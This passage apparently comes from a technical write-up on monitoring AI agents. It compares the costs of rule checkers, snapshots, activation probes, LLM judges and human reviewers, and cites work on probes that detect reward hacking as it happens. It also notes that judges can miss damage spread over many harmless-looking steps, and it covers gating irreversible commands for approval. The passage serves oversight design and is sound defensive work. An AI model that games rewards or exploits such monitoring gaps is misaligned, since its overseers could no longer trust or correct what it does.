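| Rule checker | Writing the rules | Very small |
| Snapshot comparison | Saving and comparing states | Small, unless more files change |
| Probe | Collecting labelled examples | Small cost for each extra token |
| Judge | Compute for every rollout | Proportional, or worse if it rereads |
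| Human reviewer | Staff time for every flag | Often too large to review in full |

Rule checkers are the best value when tools have narrow purposes and the developer expects many rollouts. If a rule takes $2,000 of staff time to write and replaces a judge that costs 5 cents per rollout, it pays for itself after 40,000 rollouts. For a shell, where one command can do almost anything, writing enough rules may cost more than paying for a judge.

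Snapshots and probes are well suited to long rollouts. The work of comparing snapshots depends on how much changed, not on how many steps the agent took. Probes can run throughout the rollout because they reuse activations the agent has already computed. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents its probes as an efficient way to detect reward hacking in real time. A judge can then read only the steps around a suspicious change, although it may miss damage that builds up over many harmless-looking steps.

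The acceptable delay depends on whether someone can reverse the action. In a training sandbox that the developer resets after every rollout, even a permanent deletion does no lasting harm, so judging can wait until the rollout ends. On a live system, the harness needs approval before it runs an irreversible command. If only four of the 200 commands in a rollout are irreversible, checking just those at three seconds each adds 12 seconds, compared with ten minutes for checking all 200. With so few checks, the harness could use a much slower and more careful judge, or ask a person.
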